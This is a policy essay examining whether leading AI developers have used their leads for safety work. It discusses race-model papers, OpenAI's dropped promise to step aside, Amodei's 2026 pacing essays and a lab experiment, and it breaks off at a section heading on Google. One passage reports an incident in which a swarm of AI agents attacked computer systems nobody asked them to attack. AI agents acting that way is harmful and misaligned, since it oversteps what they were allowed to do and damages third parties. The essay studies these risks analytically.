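# How leading AI developers have spent their periods of advantage

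## The claim that a leader will spend its advantage on safety, and how to test it

A few organisations build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the lead has changed hands several times since 2017. By most accounts, Google and its London laboratory DeepMind led until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and moved ahead. By 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was writing about having a lead to give up. States compete in much the same way. The United States has stayed ahead of China in AI in recent years, and it was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949.

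A lead is most naturally measured as the time a rival would need to match what the leader can do now. Many plans for safe AI depend on the leader slowing down and using that time for safety work, which includes alignment research (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards against misuse, monitoring, and security against theft or escape. The leader could instead use the time for capability work, meaning the research, training and product development that make models more able or more widely used. We can now check whether leaders choose safety or capability work by looking at close to a decade of their behaviour.

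### The argument

Stripped down, the case for wanting a careful developer in front has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Building a very capable AI system safely takes longer than building it as fast as possible. The extra time or cost is the "safety tax".
2. A developer with a large enough lead can pay the tax and still be ahead afterwards.
3. A developer that cares about safety, and has such a lead, will pay.
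4. So it is good for careful developers to be ahead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to work out why the size of the lead matters. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) is about AI far beyond human ability. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* summarises his argument that if several projects are close to building such a system and the first to finish will benefit greatly, they may all sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. If the frontrunner's lead grew longer, that group might develop AI with little disturbance from others, according to a companion guide, *Superintelligence 27*.

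In a later paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom supposes that a necessary part of the control mechanism takes six months to build and depends on the details of the finished system, so nobody can complete it in advance. A team that stops to do this work will lose first place to a less careful rival unless its lead is longer than six months. Bostrom also considers safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a frontrunner with enough of a lead can use the safe version for a while as it looks for a better method. Bostrom is describing what a lead permits, and does not predict that the leader will use it this way.

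OpenAI came closer to a promise, though only for the case in which it was behind. In its 2018 Charter, the company worried about a late race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would have reduced the competitive pressure on the leader and given it more time for safety.

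According to the same document, OpenAI also had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to be effective, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. That view predates the company. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, reproduces a message from the founding period in which Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

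The promise to step aside left OpenAI wide discretion, because the company would judge for itself which projects qualified and would settle terms case by case. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) restated the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) omits it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman now expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further, but he does not say what would trigger them. He also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but does not mention the omission of the promise to step aside.

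Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to countries instead of companies. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that the United States and its allies need a "healthy lead" over China, of perhaps two years, so that they can "cash in" part of it if safety requires. They could do this by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems do the research and progress becomes extremely fast), or by moving a large fraction of computing power to alignment. His figures make the second premise easy to check. After stopping for six months, a leader that was two years ahead would still be eighteen months ahead, while one that was two months ahead would be four months behind.

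*Against racing to AGI*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe and makes safety research less likely to work. It also calls it doubtful that the winner would dominate the losers, and argues that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at less risk. Aschenbrenner thinks an early treaty is fanciful because a state that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

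### Amodei's race to the top

The most important version of the claim for the recent record is that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and it changed within a year. In January, he thought the most constructive course was to advocate limited rules while looking for evidence that would justify stronger ones (Amodei, 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology*). By September, he wanted the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to do a growing share of the work of building its successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

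A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, he writes, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

This argument has some merit, because research time is more useful when there is something relevant to study. OpenAI reported in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But any leader could use the same reasoning at any time as an excuse to wait, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. The argument also applies to only part of safety work. A company can improve its security against theft or build up a team of testers without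 waiting for a more dangerous model.

Amodei calls his broader strategy the "race to the top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes as showing that responsible practices are possible and letting market-like forces spread them. He says explicitly that it does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

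This is a different mechanism from spending a lead. When caution attracts staff and customers, the careful company may finish further ahead than it began. That could be very good for safety, but it would be little evidence of what the company does when caution puts it at a disadvantage. Coordinated pacing doesn't test this either, because Amodei presents it as a way for developers to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

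He claims that Anthropic has passed the harder test. He writes that it has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, and that it would stop altogether if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These are a chief executive's statements about his own company, made within two weeks of its stock market debut, so they need to be checked against particular decisions.

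### Does safety cost time at all?

The first premise has critics on opposite sides. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that safety and capability trade off as neatly as Bostrom's simple race model requires. Customers may reward careful firms, and systems that work closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. If so, making systems safe puts a developer at little disadvantage, and even one with no lead can do it.

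The opposite objection is that no lead is long enough. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that nobody understands AI systems well enough to make a superintelligent one safe, however good their intentions: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." On this view, a careful leader that spends six months on alignment delays the disaster by six months at best. The argument for a careful leader therefore requires a safety tax that is high enough to matter but low enough for the leader to bear. Nobody knows how high the tax is, and we can't learn that from the conduct of past leaders, although we can learn whether they were willing to bear any of it.

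### Three reasons to expect something else

Even granting a payable tax, a leader may behave quite differently from the way the argument predicts.

A leader may use its advantage to extend its lead. Revenue from the best model buys computing power for the next one, and the model itself can help to build its successor. According to Anthropic figures reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025, and engineers shipped around eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years before. Code is a crude measure of research progress, but a developer whose advantage compounds has a stronger reason to press on than one whose advantage stays constant. Aschenbrenner's own premise in *Situational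 Awareness*, that a lead of mere months could prove decisive during an intelligence explosion, also implies that a leader would find it harder to give up a month.

On a harsher form of this view, companies will fund safety work generously while it is cheap, and will bend or drop it whenever it threatens their position. Even calls for a general pause have drawn suspicion. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that the world should have the option of one, and the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) replied that a halt by competitors is rather convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue. A convenient proposal can be right, but it isn't evidence that the company making it is willing to lose anything.

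Leading may also speed up everyone else. Amodei concedes in the November essay that the company in front can pull others upward with more force in the race to the top, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so draws others into both races, although by Amodei's own account it could exert some of the same pull from second place. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate, and so that the extra influence does not justify the acceleration.

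Suppose a leader's success prompts its rivals to invest earlier, so that the field reaches some dangerous level of ability 26 weeks sooner, and the leader then slows the whole field by six weeks. The world has 20 fewer weeks to prepare. Amodei would have to argue that the six weeks outweigh the 26 because they come when research is most productive. He may be right, but it is much harder to measure how much more those six weeks are worth than to count the weeks lost.

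A leader may also not know how far ahead it is. The chronology in *Are you really in a race?* shows that the United States had far more time than it supposed to build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941, when the fear was a German bomb, but Hitler decided against a German programme in June 1942. The first chain reaction in Chicago came six months later, and the American project continued for another two and a half years, at a cost that eventually reached 0.4% of GDP. A leader can also overestimate its lead. Aschenbrenner considered security at American AI companies so poor that China could simply steal the key methods, which might erase a comfortable lead overnight. Developers today risk both errors, because they see their rivals' released models and have to guess about the rest.

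### How to judge an episode

A leader can give up time, computing power, staff or revenue for safety, but these are not interchangeable. If a company assigns 5% of its computing power to alignment research, its next model may arrive on nearly the same date, since most of the work goes on in parallel. If it slows the whole programme by 5%, it loses time that it cannot recover. A company can therefore have a large safety team without reducing its lead. The team may do excellent work, but its size is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a delay.

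Press accounts often use "pause" for two kinds of delay. In a release delay, the developer withholds a finished model from the public but may keep using it. In a training pause, it stops or postpones training a model, which slows the development of capabilities. A developer that delays a release can lose a good deal of revenue without losing any of its lead. The delay may even lengthen the lead if the model speeds up the developer's own research while rivals have nothing to study or copy.

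For each act, it then helps to ask whether the developer chose it. A chip shortage, a failed training run or a government order can cause the same delay as a decision to be careful. A company that stops after an accident has shown less about its priorities than one that stops when nothing forces it to.

The next step is to establish whether the act weakened the company's position against its rivals. The evidence for this is usually weakest, because it depends on the schedule the company would otherwise have kept, and companies seldom publish those. A postponement may also have had no competitive effect, because the product was not ready or every competitor was waiting too.

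Finally, it matters how the company used the time. Six weeks of alignment research and security work count as safety work. If staff instead spent those weeks improving the training data to make the next model more capable, the company rescheduled its capability work and gave up very little.

The size of an act depends on these details. For example, suppose a developer is 26 weeks ahead of its nearest rival and postpones training by six weeks. If its capability stands still while the rival continues at the same pace, the lead falls to 20 weeks, so the developer has spent 6/26 of it, or 23%.

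That figure is a maximum. If the rival also stops for four of the six weeks, the lead shrinks by only two weeks, or 8%, and if the rival stops for all six, the developer has spent none of its lead. The figure is also lower if the developer's researchers keep making progress by using existing models internally. If they make half their normal progress during the delay, the lead shrinks by three weeks instead of six, or 12%. In general, the share of the lead spent is (*d*(1 − *k*) − *r*) / *L*, where *L* is the lead in weeks, *d* is the delay in weeks, *k* is the share of normal progress that continues, and *r* is the weeks of progress the rival loses by stopping.

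The 23% counts only the lead the developer already had. A developer that was pulling away also loses the further lead it would have gained. If it normally covers in one week what takes its rival two, it would have been 32 weeks ahead after those six weeks, but it is only 20 weeks ahead.

How much of a lead a six-week delay uses up depends on *L*, the length of the lead, which nobody knows. The delay would use up to 46% of a 13-week lead and up to 75% of an eight-week lead. The six-week figure comes from Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, which reported that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least that long. Amodei called this very substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, no American company has had the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for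 the democracies, and none has reliably had even the six months in Bostrom's example.

### Who led, and when

Different measures of a lead often give different results. A company can have the best research and a weak product, or the most revenue and the second-best model, and an unreleased system may be ahead of every system on public tests. The table gives the measure behind each claim and marks the disputed periods.

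| Period | In front | Measure | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1945 to August 1949 | United States, over the Soviet Union | Possession of atomic bombs; four years from Hiroshima to the first Soviet test | No |
| 2017 to late 2022 | Google and DeepMind | Published research and computing power | Yes, from 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 was the strongest language model known to the public |
| Late 2022 to about mid-2024 | OpenAI | Ability and popularity of released models; Situational Awareness puts Google's recovery at a year and a half | The start is disputed, because Google and Anthropic had unreleased models |
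| Mid-2024 to 2025 | No settled leader | Ability of released models, with first place moving between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Yes |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Commercial position, as Amodei describes it | Yes; by his account the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
| 2022 to 2026 | United States, over China | Time to match a released model; more than a year for GPT-4, by the reckoning in Situational Awareness | The size is disputed, the order much less so |

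## What race models and experiments predict about leaders

Economists have written formal models of technology races since the late 1970s, and researchers worried about AI adopted the method in the 2010s. In a model, researchers can double a lead while holding everything else fixed, which they can't do with the history of real companies. But the results depend on the assumptions. Researchers can use a model to work out the conditions under which a leader would spend its advantage on safety, but not to find out whether Google or OpenAI did so.

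The models disagree about leaders, mostly because they give a leader different things to do with its lead.

### When a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the result that most favours the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* once, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

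Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If it holds back, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. It therefore holds back as long as

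*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it wants as much safety as it can have without provoking a challenge. It chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is above 1.

With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.1 gives safety of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. A lead of 0.4 gives safety of 0.8, and any lead of 0.5 or more gives complete safety. The leader with a lead of 0.1 can't do better because the second team would overtake it. If the leader chose safety of 0.6, for example, the second team could win with safety just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to the second team, against 0.3 for holding back, so it would cut corners and win.

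In this model, the leader uses its lead for safety because it has no other use for it. Capability never grows, and finishing far ahead earns no more than finishing just ahead. Even a leader with no concern for others would take precautions, because a disaster would destroy its own prize. If a lead could also bring in revenue or speed up research, min(1, Δ/*e*) would give only the most safety a leader could choose and still win, which may be more than it would choose.

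A small lead gives a team little room for safety, and leads tend to be smaller when more teams compete. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 and enmity set at 0.5. With five teams, the chance rises to 83% because the top two are usually closer together.

If no team knew anyone's capability, including its own, the figures would be 50% and 80%, so knowledge makes the race more dangerous in this model. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close.

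### When leaders press on

In the patent race models that Christopher Harris and John Vickers published in 1985 and 1987, firms watch each other's progress and respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lists these models among studies of how laggards become discouraged. The further behind a firm falls, the less chance it has of getting the patent and the less reason it has to spend. A leader that keeps going will outspend a firm that is well behind.

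Research in these races carries no shared danger, though, so the leader may ease off to save money when nobody is close, but it never has a safety reason to stop. Patent race models can therefore show that leads tend to persist, but they offer little evidence about what a leader worried about safety would do.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds the risk of disaster to the race model. Two states advance at random intervals through three levels of knowledge about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. At the third level the technology is completely safe, so a leader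 that waits is using its lead to make deployment safer.

Whether the leader waits depends a good deal on the laggard, the state behind it. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win with, the laggard stays out until it catches up. The leader then deploys the weaker version or nothing, and the race is safer than a tie would be. But if enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with its current technology, the laggard gambles. The leader may then take more risk itself, to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case everyone would be safer if the laggard caught up.

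So, unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a longer lead doesn't always reduce the danger. The danger is often lowest when the laggard has no hope of catching up. It rises as the laggard becomes able to compete, and it can fall again once the two are level. The relationship between the United States and China looks uncomfortably like the dangerous middle case if each thinks losing would be close to catastrophic and the one behind still has good AI models.

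In the draft's model, safety research can also make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, they can settle on waiting while one is behind and deploying only the weaker version if they draw level. Research that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states would have deployed anyway.

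A companion draft by Stafford and Trager (2022) considers bargains in which the leader shares technology and the laggard agrees not to race. When the rewards for winning are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Such a bargain holds partly because the laggard can threaten to start racing again if the leader breaks its word. A very comfortable lead, like the one Aschenbrenner wanted for the democracies, might weaken that threat and make a deal harder to reach.

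*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a contest in which players race just as hard however severe the potential catastrophe is. Every player would suffer the same catastrophe, so its severity cancels out when a player compares deploying now with letting a rival go first. This assumes that the danger is about the same whoever deploys, so the result does not hold if a leader can lower the danger by stopping.

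### A leader that can pause

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a full pause to full speed, and can change their speed at any time. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of full development speed.

In the economists' model, disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm moves ahead of safety knowledge, and it ends both firms' profits for good. Of the two firms, only the leader's position affects the risk, so a leader that pauses protects itself as well as everyone else. The firms are assumed to care only about profit, and the economists note that a firm that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

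What happens depends on the rate of disaster that a race would bring:

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), firms that start level, with safety knowledge keeping up with them, cannot keep to a safe pace for ever, because either would gain by racing.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a race in which both go flat out whatever happens is no longer stable. A leader level with safety knowledge would do better to slow down for a while, even against a rival that never does.
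- Between the two, racing and pacing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of the middle case, with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 1/2 and a disaster rate of 0.9. The leader has a capability of 0.20, level with safety knowledge, and the follower has 0.10. If the leader races, it can expect 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit. If it slows to the pace at which safety knowledge grows, and the follower catches up and keeps racing, it can expect 0.3396. Their formulas give about 0.370 if the follower catches up and then slows down too. With the same lead and the same risk of disaster, the leader's better choice therefore depends on whether it expects the follower to slow down.

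A longer lead can make this leader less willing to slow down. The reward for slowing is a period in which both firms go at a safe pace, which starts only once the follower has caught up. The longer the lead, the longer the leader's advantage shrinks before that period begins. With the same values and a constant rate of danger whenever capability is ahead of safety knowledge, the formulas imply that the leader slows down if its lead is below about 0.29 and races forever if it is above that.

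The unit of time is arbitrary, so 0.29 doesn't translate into months, but the direction of the effect is meaningful and is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. In their model the leader can be careful and still keep its prize, whereas here it has to give up its lead to benefit from being careful. The effect has limits. When the danger is above the upper threshold, a leader whose capability is level with safety knowledge slows down however long its lead is. When capability is already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader keeps racing, because safety knowledge would take too long to catch up and the danger would continue while it waited.

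These results assume that the firms can see each other's progress. In a second version, each firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed time before release, so a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices. If the danger is in the middle range and stays below the upper threshold, pacing lasts only if the hidden period is short enough, with a limit of about 0.61 using the numbers above.

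Delaying a release to protect the public also hides the developer's progress, which can make it harder for the whole industry to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, could work inside companies and track what they have not released.

Knowledge helps in this model because a firm can use it to catch a rival that has broken an informal agreement. It hurt in the 2013 model, where teams raced only once and used what they knew to work out how few precautions they could get away with.

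*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models a race in which stopping is irreversible. In that model, delayed observation can keep firms racing forever. Doubt about whether the rival is rational is more harmful, and can make racing to ruin the only equilibrium. If the risk continues after a firm stops scaling, a severe but constant danger cannot end the race, because firms already exposed to it have little left to protect. They have a reason to stop only if further development increases the danger.

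### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study the number of competitors rather than who is ahead. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that the result is catastrophic. If the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes into speed, and the risk rises.

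Once enough firms are competing, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an interview for UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a firm that drops out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. A chief executive who warns of disaster while spending billions on the next model could therefore be sincere.

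Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of competitors. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because firms put some into precautions. This gives some support to the idea that comfortable companies are careful, but it concerns all the firms' wealth, not one firm's lead over the rest.

More rivals do not mean more danger in every model. In an earlier model by Polborn (2025), one of the same three authors, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each additional one reduces recklessness. All the competitors end up at the same level of activity, and only the most reckless one determines which levels are possible. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn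 from a rival's experiments. A company that waits for a rival to release first can therefore look careful when it is only waiting to learn from that rival.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the size of these forces. In the model, three identical labs go through a takeoff period, which starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a large commercial prize.

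The labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. Each lab bears only a third of the extra danger its speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. Each also gains from getting ahead of the others (the contest). The table shows the results with one or both of these removed. The 37-month figure comes from putting the 3.1% research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

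| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab will accept an extra month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, by at least 8.3 percentage points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of this, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5. Under a common rule, the delay needs to lower cumulative hazard by only 0.25 points.

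The contest's share of the total risk is harder to determine because the two forces multiply each other, so the share depends on which is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for 39%. The average of the two is 65%, and it falls to 44% if racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

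These figures describe a scenario rather than the real industry. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The 7.5 points are therefore the value needed to match a speed Gan chose in advance. The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race, which is one of the main benefits of being ahead.

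No lab in the model starts with a lead, so the model can't show how a leader would use one, but it does estimate how much a lead improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three are level. If one lab cut the share of its computing power used for research from 50% to 25%, it would arrive 4.1 months later, and its chance would fall to about 27% if its rivals carried on as before. The delay would use up roughly two-thirds of a six-month lead, and the cut would free a quarter of the lab's computing power for other uses.

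According to UChicago News, rivals in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, which would support Amodei's idea of a race to the top. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one slows the others if the prize is more than three times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speeds them up if it is less. In the baseline the ratio is exactly three, so the rivals don't react. They slow down somewhat in response to a larger sacrifice, but one lab's restraint still achieves much less than a rule for every lab.

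Devoting more computing power to safety doesn't necessarily slow labs down. In this model, if every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. But a safer race is more attractive, so the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers. For a similar reason, the safety audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence do not slow the race in the model.

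### An AI race with real players

All these models assume that firms calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people play. They recruited 471 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other player.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved the player's company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

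At the end of the race, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe at least once. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. A player who chose Unsafe once against an opponent who always chose Safe would win outright with 110.4 points. Even in the group with the highest risk, that player had only a 10% chance of losing those points, so the expected payoff was about 99.

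From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players were not. Players' general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either.

The best predictor of whether a player would choose Unsafe was the opponent's choice in the previous round. If the opponent had chosen Unsafe, the player's odds of doing the same roughly doubled. The researchers interpreted this as defensive, since a player who stays safe against an unsafe opponent loses ground.

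The evidence about leaders is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that being ahead reduces unsafe play and falling behind encourages it. In their most detailed analysis, when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26%. This effect is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. After a player chose Unsafe, a lead did not make their next choice safer. In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate these situations, leaders were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

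A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so the leaders were the people who had already taken more risks. Winners also had a higher average rate of unsafe choices than losers. An experiment would have to assign head starts at random to separate the effect of leading from the kind of person who ends up in the lead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

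Even so, leaders did seem to ease off in one situation, after both players had been safe. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to do the same. It fits less well with the idea that a lead alone makes people careful.

### From players to companies

Simulation games give players more freedom. In "Intelligence Rising", a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, participants act as rival companies and governments and can negotiate with one another. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues published strategic lessons from it in 2025. These games are good for finding moves that a mathematical model has left out, such as a secret deal or a theft of technology. They are poor evidence of how often leaders slow down, because each session unfolds differently and the people running it influence what happens.

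Students and online volunteers are not chief executives, but the experiment is still useful evidence that people feel a pull to match an opponent's risky move. If they often do so with only £2 at stake, it is reasonable to suspect that executives feel the same pull, and it may well be stronger with billions at stake.

The experiment is much weaker evidence of how strong the pull is in a company. A player decides alone, within two minutes, and never meets the opponent again, whereas a company has a board, investors, safety staff who may resign, and customers who may leave after an accident. Some of these would make a company more careful than a player and others less careful, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

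The game also leaves out two things that matter for leaders. Being ahead did not speed up a player's next step, although it may speed up a real developer's. The setback also hit only the winner, so a player who was behind could gamble at the end and risk only losing the race. A real catastrophe would hurt the losers too, which should make developers who are behind somewhat more careful than these players were.

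Finally, players saw their opponent's last move, total progress and accumulated risk after every round. Companies have to guess at much of this. If a company responds mainly to what it thinks its rivals are doing, as the players did to what they saw, a false rumour about a competitor's unreleased model could make it speed up.

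## Google and DeepMind before ChatGPT, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that nearly all large language models now use. Google had owned DeepMind since 2014, and its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of almost $283 billion in 2022. Google was at least as well placed as any other AI company to give up time for safety. It kept its best chatbots and image generators from the public for years, which at first glance suggests that it used its advantage to be cautious.

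### How far ahead Google was

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) identifies which companies introduced the techniques used in the ten largest language models that companies had publicly documented by June 2023. Google's techniques, excluding DeepMind's, were the most widely used, appearing about three times as often as OpenAI's.

This is better evidence of influence than of a lead. Google had published its techniques, so rivals could use them, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on one of them, the transformer. Google's advantage in computing power was shorter-lived. Its laboratories carried out the largest training runs for much of the 2010s, but OpenAI, founded in 2015, soon matched DeepMind's biggest. By the estimates Cottier and colleagues used, training GPT-4 took about three times as much computation as training PaLM 2, Google's strongest language model in mid-2023.

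Google's clearest lead was in conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, January 2020) described the company's chatbot Meena, which scored 79% on a measure that averages how often replies make sense and how often they are specific to the conversation. People scored 86%, and the best of the other chatbots tested scored about 56%. Google's researchers devised the measure, and it is forgiving. On a slightly different version of the test, a program that only replied "I don't know" or "ok" got 35%.

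Meena's successor, LaMDA, had up to 137 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), about 50 times as many as Meena. But OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Google published larger language models from 2021 on, though the first of them used only a small part of their parameters for each word. Among models that use all their parameters for each word, DeepMind passed GPT-3 in December 2021 with Gopher, at 280 billion, and Google followed in 2022 with PaLM, at 540 billion. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but from 2020 on, Google's lead over OpenAI in language models was probably a matter of months, and at times Google may have had no lead.

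### What Google held back

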